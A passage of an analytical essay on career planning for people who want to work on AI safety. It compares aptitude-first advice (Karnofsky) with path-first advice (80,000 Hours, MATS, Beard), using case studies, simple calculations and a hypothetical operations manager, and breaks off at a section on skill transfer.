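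Information security comes fourth even though Karnofsky regarded it as almost a path, and it still leaves people with many options. A security engineer would find it hard to leave the field and keep the value of her training, but she can change employer and industry fairly easily. Karnofsky quotes Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who expected that people who trained in security could still have lucrative careers if they never found a job reducing catastrophic risks.

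In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours contrasts specialist skills with transferable ones, but the distinction is confusing. The guide lists information security as a specialist skill while saying that companies badly want it. It also lists applied mathematics as a specialist skill, but recommends it because so many other fields use it. Most of the specialist skills are deep and slow to learn, but only some, such as AI governance, are tied to a single problem.

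The MATS types also differ in how easily organisations can hire them from outside AI safety. yams and colleagues found that organisations often hire Amplifiers with little experience of AI safety, while Iterators from outside can need six months or more of further training. They thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside, because the best way to learn to reason about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. The claim about Amplifiers depends on a loose definition, however. Their report introduces Amplifiers as people who know enough to be useful as researchers, and an excellent manager from an insurance company wouldn't yet meet that definition.

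### Units of skill or convenient labels

According to MATS's follow-up study of late 2025, governance work consists largely of explaining technical matters to non-experts through meetings, memos, briefs and reports. A congressional memo has to fit what a committee can do, and a busy staffer must be able to grasp it in a few minutes. A video has to keep the attention of people who can leave at any time, and making one involves filming, editing and perhaps being likeable on camera. Both count as communication, but someone good at one may not be good at the other.

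80,000 Hours' *Communicating ideas* describes communication as "a very broad skill set" that includes writing, video, marketing and public relations. The article (Todd and Hilton, 2023) also includes community building, which Karnofsky treats as a separate aptitude. In *Emma's quick takes*, a communications worker singles out the ability to translate between groups by putting the ideas of researchers or philosophers into terms another audience can follow. Writing a memo and making a video might both draw on this ability, but so might much of management, where someone has to explain the engineers' work to the finance department.

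The lists also put the same job under different aptitudes. Karnofsky files public relations under organisation building but mentions jobs in that field as training for communicators. He also includes event management in organisation building, but counts conference organisers among his examples of community builders. The 2026 guide puts in-person events under communications, so a conference organiser could reasonably claim three aptitudes for the same work.

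One problem is that some categories describe a purpose. Karnofsky distinguishes organisation builders, who help an institution achieve its existing goals, from people in politics and bureaucracy, who use their position to give other goals more weight. Two civil servants might do the same tasks, such as chairing meetings and drafting budgets, but fall into different categories because of what they hope to change.

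Justifying a category as a real unit of skill would require showing that its parts go together. One could ask a few hundred people to write a policy memo, make an explanatory video and plan a budget, and have judges score the results without knowing who produced them. If the people who wrote good memos also tended to make good videos, but were no better than average at budgets, "communication" would describe a real unit of skill. If they were better at all three, the results would mainly show that some people are generally able or hard-working. Evidence that practice at one task helps people learn another faster would be stronger still, because aptitudes are supposed to be things people build.

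Job histories would also help. If people who leave journalism for policy writing do well sooner than equally able people who come from accounting, that is some reason to group journalism and policy writing together. But these records can mislead, because employers who already think the two are similar will give former journalists more chances.

None of the five lists uses evidence of this kind. A 2017 analysis by 80,000 Hours ranked judgement and decision-making first among the skills required by the most attractive jobs. This suggests that employers value what they call judgement, but not that someone who judges grant applications well would also judge military threats well.

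Informed people should also agree about who belongs in a category, but they sometimes disagree about Amplifiers. Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety* and considers himself an Amplifier, suggested to Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, that more Amplifiers should apply for operations jobs. Kidd replied that the two roles were quite different. He compared Amplifiers to technical programme managers, who coordinate engineers and usually have some technical experience, and complained that effective altruists had long called everything except research "operations".

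It is also unclear who counts as an Iterator. A researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, objected in the comments on the 2024 report that it understated the importance of research engineers, who build the tools for large experiments. A co-author of the report replied that research engineers were mostly Iterators, though with different technical requirements. But if the requirements differ enough, a fast experimenter may be of little use to a team that needs someone to build its infrastructure, and the team couldn't tell from the label which kind of Iterator a candidate was.

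The meaning of Connector has also shifted. In 2024 Connectors linked theory to experiments, whereas MATS's follow-up describes them as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is much rarer. The follow-up says the three types have held up fairly well, but that governance jobs fit Amplifier only roughly because many of them require technical knowledge, an understanding of government and the ability to explain things to non-experts.

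There is some evidence that the MATS types distinguish different abilities. Most interviewees didn't think a test of intelligence or programming was enough to identify a promising Connector, and preferred extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. For Iterators, yams and colleagues were content to compare them by programming tests and the number of papers of similar quality. Several interviewees also said research vision seemed to go with a lack of collaborative skills, such as willingness to compromise.

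That last observation may reflect which researchers employers meet. Suppose that half of 100 researchers have strong vision, half collaborate well, and the two traits are unrelated. Then 25 have both, 25 have only vision, 25 only collaborate well, and 25 have neither. If employers never interview the last group, they meet only the other 75. Among those, half of the people with vision collaborate well, compared with all of the people without it, so the two traits seem to conflict even though they are unrelated among the full 100.

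Poorly defined jobs make aptitudes harder to classify. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* argued that AI safety organisations often can't say what they need in jobs outside their core work, and so ask for the wrong things. If so, categories based on what employers request will reflect some of that confusion.

A category can still be useful if it isn't a single skill. Under "communication", a student might find options she hadn't considered, such as journalism, podcasting or a job at a think tank. The category is less useful for deciding whether she is on track, because running a popular video channel is little evidence of how well she would write for congressional staff. She could test that by writing three memos and asking a former staffer which ones he would have read to the end.

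## The case for aiming at a specific role or problem

Someone aiming at a specific path can start from something that has to happen for AI to go well. For example, if governments agree to limit the computing power companies may use to train a model, somebody will have to inspect data centres and judge whether the owners are hiding chips. An inspector needs to know about hardware and about how governments have deceived arms inspectors in the past. A graduate who wants that job can start studying both this year. She probably wouldn't learn both by going wherever she could learn fastest, because hardly any ordinary employer needs the combination.

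### Working backwards from what must happen

About six months after reading Karnofsky's essay *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021), one reader commented that it had probably been "net-negative" for their plans. They had taken from it that they could carry on much as before, with slightly more attention to a few aptitudes such as research and building organisations. They now thought this was a bad plan, and that if many people followed it, there was little chance anyone would solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They wanted readers to identify which skills might help the future go well before acquiring them.

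The commenter added that people should be suspicious of career advice if they take it seriously and still end up doing roughly what they had already planned. If 90% of good plans and 90% of bad ones fit a framework, fitting it is no evidence that a plan is good. Karnofsky's list is so broad that most graduates who read the essay will find they are already building one of its aptitudes. His signs of being on track do rule out some plans, since a manager who never gets promoted should try something else. But promotions are evidence only that she is good at the work, which AI safety may not need.

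In *Two views on impact*, a personal draft from 2026, Brewer argues more generally that it would be surprising if the most useful work were also the most exciting, because people's tastes also depend on their friends' opinions, job titles and where they want to live. When the two seem to coincide, motivated reasoning is a likely explanation. Brewer also gives the counterargument that people do their best work on things they care about, and that being outstanding can outweigh a tenfold difference in the problem's importance.

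Brewer also answers that reply in the draft, in support of the path-first side. People often enjoy general features of work, such as close teamwork, quick feedback or technical puzzles, and many problems offer these. Someone who likes quick feedback can therefore choose a problem for its importance and then look for a job within it that offers quick feedback. Brewer remained undecided between the two views.

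The commenter's experience isn't strong evidence against Karnofsky. They hadn't reread the essay, and they suspected that their new path was also flawed because they were neglecting long-term skills. The warning also applies less to someone who chose her existing plans by asking what AI safety needed. If she follows the advice and her plans don't change, that may be because they were already good.

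A target also helps people decide which version of an aptitude to learn. In a comment on the same essay, a web developer for effective altruist organisations recommended that people who could already program a little take an engineering job at almost any technology company, which would spend months training them. Another commenter mostly agreed, but doubted that a couple of years at Google would be much help to someone who wanted to start a project independently, because Google's engineers learn its own tools and improve existing software bit by bit rather than building something from scratch. This commenter recommended a small, high-quality start-up for someone who hoped to do web development for effective altruist organisations. Both jobs teach software engineering, so people need to know what they want the skill for before they can choose between them.

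Starting with the problem may even work for founders. Karnofsky advised people not to found an organisation unless they badly wanted that particular one to exist. A commenter replied that charities from Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains founders and supplies them with ideas, had succeeded more consistently than this advice would predict. Their founders could start from someone else's analysis of what was missing. The commenter recognised that careful selection and training might explain the results, so they don't show that anyone can develop a founder's conviction from a good proposal.

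### Short climbs in a young field

A beginner working on a problem that appeared last year has no competitors with decades of experience in it, unlike a beginner in an old profession. Linch, another commenter on Karnofsky's essay, argued that outstanding success in new areas often comes from short, extremely intense periods of work.

Linch's first example was early cryptocurrency trading, where he thought the winners were talented people who saw the opportunity and were willing to change their lives to take it. His second was the COVID-19 pandemic. He thought that amateur short-term forecasts, Youyang Gu's epidemic modelling and VaccinateCA, a project to help Californians find vaccines, were mostly better than similar work by established experts. His third was AI safety, where his impression from outside the field was that fairly junior people did much of the most important work.

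Linch expected the critical period for AI to be similar, with much of the work done by generally competent people ready to drop everything for a problem that was nobody's speciality. If so, it might be better to practise by working on smaller emergencies now than to spend ten or twenty years advancing in a competitive profession. He also reported that over 60% of the longtermists he knew with doctorates from top universities regretted finishing them, and over 80% of those with medical degrees regretted finishing theirs. These are one person's estimates about his acquaintances, many of whom wanted to do research for which conventional success may be a poor guide.

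Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant to recommend collecting credentials, and was sceptical of advanced degrees for anyone not confident they wanted a career that required one. He accepted the main point, that people can succeed at new and neglected problems with much less preparation. He thought moving into such an area could be an excellent choice because it brings responsibility and career capital early.

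But Karnofsky doubted that the areas newcomers could learn quickly would reliably be the ones that mattered most. In a crisis, he expected openings for people high up in AI companies and governments, people who knew how to run large projects, people with big audiences or networks, and people who had spent years working with large AI models or studying the main risks. A generalist who had just dropped everything could fill none of these openings. He also didn't think people needed much practice at dropping everything, provided they weren't too attached to their current jobs.

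Linch had already conceded that experts produced the mRNA vaccines and much of the testing and genetic sequencing. He had also conceded that many successful cryptocurrency traders already had relevant skills, having been excellent programmers or financial traders. And he admitted that someone who always works at emergency pace may be too absorbed to notice the next opportunity.

The examples on each side involve different kinds of work. One person with a computer can publish a forecast, and everyone can soon see whether it was right, but running a government department depends on other people's trust and on years of dealing with them. Direct entry therefore looks most promising for research and new projects, where a beginner needs little permission and can quickly find out whether the work is any good. Even there, Linch's examples are all people who succeeded, so we can't tell from them how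 many amateur forecasters were wrong.

Karnofsky's list of slow achievements doesn't clearly favour general preparation, though. Someone who wants years of experience with large AI models has to start working with them, and someone who joins a small AI company early may be one of its senior managers five years later. Another commenter, later in their career, defended Karnofsky by saying that much of what people learn at work has nothing to do with the topic. They learn to manage a boss, plan their time and ask for help effectively, and the commenter said their ability to contribute grows enormously over the first five to ten years. That may be true, but people can also learn these things at an AI safety organisation, if one will hire them.

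### Three months to a job

Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours and former legislative staffer in Canada, thinks people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months if they are efficient and driven (*How to speedrun your AI safety job search and upskilling*, 2026).

The first step is a couple of dozen hours of reading and podcasts. At Beard's suggested pace of about half an hour a day, 24 hours would take nearly seven weeks, so anyone hoping to finish in three months has to do other things at the same time. The aim is for a candidate to be able to talk to someone at an AI safety conference for half an hour and convince them that she understands the main problems and a few possible solutions. She should also have tentative opinions about how fast AI will progress and which organisations have sensible plans. These help her decide where to apply, because a think tank and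 a research nonprofit may look for quite different opinions.

Next she compares her experience with job advertisements and tries out several kinds of work, spending no more than a weekend or a few evenings on each. She might do part of a technical course, write about a think tank's report, build a data dashboard or organise an event. Beard advises most people to consider more options at first and narrow them down after getting some feedback.

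Then she applies. Beard suggests sending about a quarter of her applications to dream jobs and half to her main target. Depending on her situation, the rest could go to safer jobs outside AI safety where she could spend a year building a particular skill. Meanwhile she should meet people in the field, preferably in a city such as London, San Francisco or Washington, and publish her work where they can see it. 80,000 Hours found one of its employees, Luca, this way. He had built a platform that matched people with AI safety opportunities, and someone recommended him when the organisation wanted to improve its job board. He still had to pass a multi-stage assessment.

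In a May 2026 interview, *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours recommends Beard's guide and says it is very possible to enter operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months. He suggests asking an organisation what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate for a given role. Only someone with a specific role in mind can ask this, and the answer could save her a lot of guesswork.

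Preparing quickly is most plausible for people who already meet most of a job's requirements and mainly lack knowledge of the field. An experienced event manager might learn enough about AI safety in two months to become a strong candidate for an events role. A recent graduate with no events experience could do the same reading and still be unable to run an event.

If applications fail, Beard recommends deliberate practice, which means setting specific goals slightly beyond one's current ability and getting feedback on each attempt. People without much relevant experience may first need a year outside the field, in software engineering, congressional staffing or communications. An aptitude-first planner might take the same job, but someone following Beard's advice takes it to gain what she lacks for a role she has already tried to get, and she has a date in mind for trying again.

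His main evidence is that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. We can't infer from this how often the steps work. Suppose he had advised 200 people, of whom 180 followed the steps and 20 didn't, and that one in ten of each group found a job. Then 18 of the 20 people who found jobs would have followed the steps, even though the steps made no difference. To judge the guide, we would need to know how many people followed it and are still looking.

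### One person who did it in three months

In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*, Lucie describes leaving her work as a software engineer in France and getting a job organising AI policy events three months later. When she began looking in the summer of 2023, she expected to need a few years to build the skills and connections for a significant job.

Lucie applied for any training programme, fellowship or entry-level job that seemed interesting and within reach. She found the employers' work tests were good training in themselves. She also volunteered at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, where she ran events, proofread documents, facilitated meetings and looked for tasks that everyone else was neglecting. In December its director, Charbel, heard that Nicolas Miailhe needed someone to run a policy event. Lucie had ignored the advertisement because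 it required event-planning experience and was for an internship, which she assumed was only for students. Charbel contacted her personally, and she got the job.

She organised a two-day seminar for policymakers from around the Pacific, and later an AI safety event in Paris alongside an international summit. The work was mostly ordinary operations. She wrote to speakers and suppliers, compared venues, kept task lists and got decisions approved. Knowing about AI safety helped mainly at the beginning, when she was planning the programme and choosing whom to invite.

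The three months are the time between her two jobs, and much of her preparation came earlier. She had spent two years in the French effective altruism and AI safety communities, read widely about the subject, attended several conferences and volunteered at CeSIA. She also lived with two people who worked on AI safety. The change took more than two years from when she first got involved.

Lucie says Charbel's recommendation was the most important reason she was hired, and Miailhe told her it was the main reason he accepted her. He also needed a French speaker who knew about AI safety and could start immediately, which probably left him with few candidates. Savings and unemployment benefits allowed her to accept a low salary before she knew whether she would get a grant. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a post urging people to start doing the work themselves, suggests that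 people without enough savings should first earn enough to go several years without a job. Another points out that most people can find four to eight hours a week for the work while keeping a job.

Her account is still a useful example of how people get in, and it shows that someone can get an AI policy job without having done one before. She concludes that entering the field without prior experience is somewhat easy if one takes the initiative and accepts some trade-offs, though she warns that her account may not generalise to anyone else. People who tried the same thing and failed have less reason to write about it, so her account can't show how many people in her position would have succeeded.

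Moving so quickly also caused her difficulty later. Running a large event with little experience or supervision was the hardest job she had ever done, and she wished she had made a fixed amount of mentoring each week a condition of accepting it. She did become good at event planning and much better at managing a difficult project alone, so she developed much of the aptitude after choosing her target, while working to a deadline.

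Relationships also mattered in the late-career move described in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*. That move ended in June 2025 with a job as operations director at MATS. Fellowships are another way in, but they are hard to get. According to *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, acceptance rates below 5% are very common in AI safety. An applicant with an independent 3.5% chance at each of 20 programmes would have about an even chance of getting into at least one. But the chances aren't independent, because a weakness that leads one programme to reject an applicant will probably lead others to do the same.

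The programmes should be able to provide better evidence about direct entry, because they know whom they rejected. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster. In its survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These figures are the participants' own estimates, and they support a modest claim about speed.

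### What a career page asks for

In its career review of AI safety technical research, 80,000 Hours distinguishes contributors, who mainly carry out research, from research leads, who propose projects and set a team's direction.

| Role | Signs that someone is ready or suited | Usual preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor to empirical research | Can write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work | A job in software or machine learning engineering |
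| Research lead | Could get into a leading doctoral programme in machine learning | A doctorate, or promotion from a contributor role |
| Contributor to theoretical research | Could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science | Often a doctorate, though not always |

The first test comes from a hiring manager at Anthropic, who said that someone able to do this would get an interview straight away. Even a person who fails it can find it useful, because she can choose a library, read its list of unsolved bugs and see how far she gets. If she can't follow the code, she knows what to learn next and doesn't need to spend the month on linear algebra. The review also recommends finding out how much machine learning a role requires before spending hundreds of hours studying it.

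Preparation for the other roles can be slow. The review suggests that a place in a top-20 doctoral programme in machine learning probably requires something like a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference. Getting these may take a year or two as a research assistant, and the doctorate then takes four to six. A plan that works backwards from "research lead" can therefore take five to eight years. A strong software engineer, by contrast, can apply for contributor roles immediately. The review says that exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year, while others may need several.

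Theoretical research has a less definite test of fit. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said it was open to people with no research background and listed four signs of fit: creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and having thought a lot about alignment. A student can work on all four for a year without knowing whether she is close to qualifying. For practice, the review suggests reading about a topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spending about as long trying to come up with new ideas.

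Targets can also go out of date. The centre's criteria date from 2023, and Todd said in 2026 that AI was very good at software engineering tasks lasting several hours. An employer may now learn less from a candidate's bug fix, because an AI system might have done most of the work. Someone preparing for a particular test should check occasionally that employers still use it.

### Good advice for a community, bad advice for its best members

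The commenter who regretted following Karnofsky's essay still thought a safer plan based on aptitudes was probably right for many people. But they thought exceptional people should aim more directly at what they wanted to change and take bigger risks, for example by founding start-ups. If a broad range of people did the same, most would fail, and the community would be full of people with failed projects just when it needed them.

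This assumes that a community should be more cautious than its best members, but its size is usually a reason to take more risk. Suppose a steady career does 10 units of good, while a start-up has a 5% chance of doing 300 and otherwise does none. The start-up does 15 on average. If 100 people found start-ups whose fortunes are independent, their expected total is 1,500 units, and they have roughly a three-in-four chance of exceeding the 1,000 they would have done in steady careers. A community that cares only about the total therefore has less reason to avoid the gamble than a single founder who needs an income.

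So the argument holds only if ordinary readers have worse odds. If their chance of success is 2%, which may well be realistic, a start-up does only 6 units of good on average and the steady career is the better choice. But the average also depends on what failed founders do next. If they learn enough to do 5 units of good afterwards, it rises to 10.9, slightly more than the steady career. The commenter expected failed founders to be of little use, whereas Karnofsky thought that trying to create an organisation one was extremely excited about could be a great learning experience. Many of the start-ups might also fail together, because they could rely on the same mistaken idea about which work matters.

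Direct routes are also often no riskier than building aptitudes, though the commenter treats them as the bold choice. 80,000 Hours says that technical safety research is very competitive but leaves people with lots of backup options. An engineer who tries and fails to join a safety team can still work as an engineer. Someone who joins a government department hoping to run it in twenty years is building an aptitude, but her plan is unlikely to succeed.

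Finally, the advice depends on readers knowing whether they are exceptional. Karnofsky published his essay on an open forum, so he couldn't choose his readers. If he had told only exceptional people to aim directly, readers would have decided whether to do so based on their confidence rather than their ability. Some of Beard's advisees told him they had nothing to contribute, then found AI safety jobs a few months later.

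Experts also find it hard to tell which junior researchers will turn out strongest. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers, on a ten-point scale. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Both might reasonably have concluded that advice for exceptional people did not apply to them.

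A reader doesn't have to know whether she is exceptional before she tries for a particular role. She can spend a few weekends on the kind of work it involves, show the results to someone who does that job, and apply while she still has her present one. If she keeps failing the same kind of work test, she has learned which skill she lacks and can decide whether it is worth a year of practice.

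## Positions that combine skills and targets

80,000 Hours has at different times told people to build skills they can use anywhere, to aim for particular careers, and to do some of each. It usually changed its advice after noticing that readers had misunderstood it. Karnofsky first wrote about aptitudes and two years later published a list of particular jobs.

### Flexible career capital and the retreat from it

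In its career guide, 80,000 Hours (2017) listed two common mistakes for people starting out: ignoring opportunities to invest in themselves, and failing to build "flexible career capital", which is useful in many careers. Management consulting was a typical way to get it. 80,000 Hours' *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)* recommended the job to people with strong academic records who weren't sure about their long-term plans, because it kept their options open.

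By December 2017, 80,000 Hours thought some readers had taken this too far. In *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, it wrote that engaged readers were going into consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups. It thought these were rarely the best early jobs for anyone focused on its top problems, and blamed its guide for overemphasizing flexibility. It now wanted most of these readers to enter a "priority path", one of the careers it recommended most highly, or perhaps go to graduate school.

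80,000 Hours reasoned that people who already know they want to work on AI usually gain more from AI-specific skills and contacts than from ones that are useful everywhere. They can also build career capital in a job that does good immediately. Organisations in some priority paths had high discount rates, meaning they much preferred a good recruit now to the same recruit later. At a discount rate of 50% a year, someone who could join today would have to become one and a half times as useful to justify spending a year elsewhere.

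The last reason soon looked weaker. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours admitted that it should have been more sceptical of the discount rates in its survey of employers, partly because it hadn't thought enough about how much senior staff time new recruits take up. It didn't think this changed its core advice.

80,000 Hours' own results didn't settle whether direct entry was better either. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reported that the organisation had concentrated on getting engaged readers into priority paths, and that the number of career changes it rated as especially valuable had risen from 19 to 50. But 80,000 Hours later found that, when valuing these changes, it had taken credit for getting people into careers sooner without properly allowing for the career capital they would have gained in the meantime. For example, a civil servant who moves into AI policy two years early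 misses two years of practice in government, which is the kind of loss an aptitude-first adviser would worry about.

People who aimed at a specific path also risked having its requirements change. In early 2018, several leading people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three doctoral programmes in machine learning. Some people 80,000 Hours had advised in 2017 were following older recommendations, and it wasn't sure enough of the new standard to tell them to switch. It took some comfort from the fact that most of them were studying machine learning. Although their target was narrow, this gave them fairly flexible career capital, because it also prepared them for AI policy, engineering and well-paid work.

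*The career and the community* (2019) objected to the new emphasis on specific skills, arguing that people often become influential because of their broader career capital. An outstanding AI policy researcher, for example, may have less influence than a weaker one whom ministers already know. The piece also argued that 80,000 Hours' description of the effective altruism movement as "skills-constrained" could mislead readers as badly as "talent-constrained" had.

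In *Before committing to management consulting*, 80,000 Hours responded to a related worry, that direct work is poor training. It compared strategy consulting, which it considered the best prestigious corporate job for career capital, with work at a good nonprofit, which people often considered the worst early step in a priority path. It concluded that consulting wasn't obviously better even as training. If so, someone who can get the nonprofit job has little reason to go into consulting first. But beginners can't always get a job at a good nonprofit or tell which ones are good.

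Readers could easily have missed the change. 80,000 Hours planned to publish an article clarifying its position in January 2018, but a year later it had published nothing on the subject and had only just added a note to the old page. A PDF of the guide from 80,000 Hours (2023) still listed failing to build flexible career capital as a mistake.

### Back to skills, then closer to the work

The emphasis on paths also caused misunderstandings. In early 2020, an 80,000 Hours staff member asked several engaged members of the effective altruism community how highly they thought the organisation valued AI careers relative to other longtermist work. Their answers were two to five times higher than the staff's own. Readers had also become too focused on jobs at effective altruist organisations, which had few positions.

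In its 2024 series for readers who neglected career capital, 80,000 Hours advised them to "build useful skills". It argued that a few jobs do far more good than most, and that career capital is one of the main ways to get them. Someone who neglects it may therefore give up a lot of impact later for a little now. 80,000 Hours thought this applied even to urgent problems, and said that AI timelines didn't much affect whether to do a machine learning doctorate.

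It also said that people can often build career capital by working directly on an important problem. It had made the same point in 2017, when it was trying to get people out of consulting, but its readers were now making the opposite mistake.

Benjamin Todd then spent most of a year revising the guide for publication as a book in May 2026, according to *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May*. In the new chapter on career capital, 80,000 Hours still lists failing to invest in oneself as the first mistake, but the second is now failing to find out what will advance one's career most efficiently. 80,000 Hours also adds a third mistake, waiting too long to have an impact, citing the urgency of the world's problems and the speed at which AI could change things.

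The chapter describes people who made opposite mistakes. Kate joined a nonprofit straight after university, soon found she couldn't advance, and went back to the corporate sector for several years. Lauren Kuhns finished a doctorate in psychology and found it didn't help much with the jobs she wanted.

To avoid both, 80,000 Hours advises people to ask someone a few steps ahead of them what would help most over the next year. The answer is usually something as close as possible to the real work. Daniel Ziegler, for example, already had a general skill, programming, when he left college and wanted to research AI safety. He asked Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, how to get in. To learn the rest of what he needed for a job there, he and a housemate spent six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers and reproducing the main algorithms. He then got a job on OpenAI's safety team.

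For people who don't know where they want to end up, 80,000 Hours instead recommends going wherever they will learn fastest. Karnofsky gave job candidates very similar advice. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* also recommends small, growing organisations, as he did, and suggests that people who can't find a suitable job spend 3 to 12 months on a skill they can prove to employers. Much like the old consulting profile, 80,000 Hours recommends flexibility only to people who are still undecided, but consulting is no longer the usual way to get it.

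### Karnofsky's list of jobs

In 2023, Karnofsky named four ways to reduce the risks from advanced AI: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, careful AI companies, and strong security. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, he then listed jobs that would help.

| Work | What a person needs |
|---|---|
| AI safety research and engineering | Technical ability, not necessarily in AI |
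| Information security | Security expertise, or willingness to start in a junior job, probably outside AI |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Open to generalists, with major pros and cons |
| Government and think tanks that advise it | Open to generalists, but probably slow to have an effect |
| Politics | Open to generalists who have a clear view of which politicians to help |
| Forecasting | A strong record of accurate forecasts; possible part-time |
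| Helping others learn about the issues and find jobs | Varied; open to generalists |
| Projects with little guidance, such as drafting safety standards | An immediate feeling of "That's me" |

This looks like path-first planning, since he worked backwards from a problem to the jobs. But his advice on when to take one of them came directly from his earlier essay. He thought it was bad to rush into a job that was a mediocre fit, and better to build skills outside AI, if necessary, while waiting for a great fit. He also told people to keep their options open, because it was hard to predict which skills would be useful and he expected the list to change a lot from year to year.

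So the list mostly applies his view to one problem. He had now chosen the problem, which his 2021 essay left open, but he still let a person's fit decide the job. He also put more weight on judgement. He wrote that in most of these jobs, people can't simply take instructions and apply narrow skills. He advised readers to form their own views of the main risks, or to work for an organisation whose leaders they had confidence in.

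### Adding an understanding of the problem

*How to think about careers*, an essay based on a talk by Emma Abele of the Global Challenges Project, advises people both to get very good at one of Karnofsky's aptitudes and to keep improving their understanding of how to make the world better. It says they should choose internships mainly for what they will learn, and set aside regular time, such as every Sunday, to work on that understanding.

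The essay argues against searching a list of approved careers for one that matches a person's degree. It compares two students who read on the 80,000 Hours website that AI safety research is important. Bob starts taking computer science classes and applying for jobs. Alice spends hundreds of hours working out what the risks are and whether 80,000 Hours' reasoning is sound. According to the essay, Alice is likely to do much more to reduce the risk, because the field most needs people who can decide for themselves what to do.

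That seems doubtful as it stands. At five hours a week, 300 hours would take Alice more than a year, and by then Bob may be able to fix a safety team's code while she can only discuss its research plan. The comparison makes more sense if both can program equally well. Alice can then choose between two teams by judging their research, and she will notice sooner if her own team's work stops being useful, whereas Bob depends on someone else to tell him.

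This understanding includes more than field context, because Alice also asks whether AI is the right problem for her. Karnofsky's alternative, working for trusted leaders, takes less time but still requires knowing enough to choose them.

Karnofsky treats enjoyment as a useful guide to what people will become good at, whereas the essay says interests change so easily that they shouldn't play a major part in career decisions. Its main example is Jason Matheny, who studied art history and later worked on HIV prevention, cultivated meat and existential risk research before holding senior jobs in the US government. His career shows that a first degree needn't decide what someone goes on to do, but not that most people would come to enjoy whatever they judged important.

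*Your Goal Isn't Really to Get a Job*, which grew out of a talk to students by someone who has worked with 80,000 Hours, recommends first choosing a large, neglected and solvable problem, then building the skills it needs. Abele's approach lets someone begin improving an aptitude before choosing the problem. The talk's slogan is "get good, be known", which is nearly the same as the 2026 guide's.

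### An operations manager with three possible plans

Nadia is a hypothetical 27-year-old operations manager at a logistics firm who wants to help with AI safety. She schedules drivers, negotiates with suppliers and supervises 15 people. The table applies each position's general advice to her.

| | Aptitude-first | Path-first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Join a small, growing company in any industry where she would also hire people and manage a budget | Aim to run operations at an AI safety research nonprofit; ask two people in such jobs what she lacks, learn it, and apply within three months | Study AI safety one evening a week and meet people who work in it; apply there and elsewhere, comparing what each job would teach her |
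| Sign of failure after a year | No raise or wider duties, and no impressive colleague who would recommend her warmly | Repeated rejections at the same stage, although suitable jobs were available | Better at operations but unable to say which AI safety organisations she would turn down, or the reverse |
| Fallback | Try another aptitude in a small project while keeping an ordinary operations job | Take a job for a year that teaches the missing skill, or choose a neighbouring role | If her understanding is weak, work for leaders she has reason to trust; if her operations work is weak, find a better manager or another kind of work |

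If a well-run, growing AI safety nonprofit offers Nadia a job with more responsibility, she should take it under all three plans. An aptitude-first adviser would say she was building an aptitude, a path-first adviser would say she had reached her target, and 80,000 Hours would call the job good career capital with immediate impact.

They disagree when the nonprofit's job is narrow and a furniture company offers her a better one. Karnofsky would probably recommend the furniture company if the nonprofit's job was also dull. A path-first adviser would favour the nonprofit if the job there was a realistic step towards running its operations. 80,000 Hours would recommend going to the company first only if that would lead to a significantly more senior nonprofit job.

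80,000 Hours gives a rough calculation for someone who expects to have only five years to be useful. If she spends the first year making herself 30% more productive for the other four, she does 5.2 years' worth of work instead of 5. Applied to Nadia, this assumes she would learn nothing at the nonprofit. If she started there immediately and was 10% more productive after the first year, she would do 5.4 years' worth. Over five years, choosing the furniture company makes sense only if it improves her productivity by at least 25 percentage points more than the nonprofit would. Over twenty years, a difference of just over five points is enough, so two advisers who agree about both jobs could still disagree about which she should take if they expect her to have different amounts of time.

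Advisers would also judge her progress differently. Suppose Nadia takes the furniture job, is promoted twice in a year and never speaks to anyone in AI safety. An aptitude-first adviser would say she is on track, while a path-first adviser would ask when she means to apply. Under the combined plan, she has done half of what she set out to do and should spend her next free evening on AI safety.

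## Whether skill learned in one domain carries to another

Nadia may learn to manage people well at the furniture company, but AI safety benefits only if she can do the same at a research nonprofit. Psychologists call this transfer. Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to those a person has practised, as when a mechanic who has learned to repair one model of car can repair the next. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that have little in common with the practised ones. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of studying algebra to get better at Chinese.

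Psychologists generally agree that skills often transfer between similar tasks (near transfer), but many doubt that they transfer between very different ones (far transfer) at all. This doesn't necessarily count against the advice to train in one industry and help in another, because people in very different industries can spend much of the day on the same tasks. For example, a conversation with an employee who keeps missing deadlines goes much the same way at a furniture company as at an AI safety organization.

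### Identical elements

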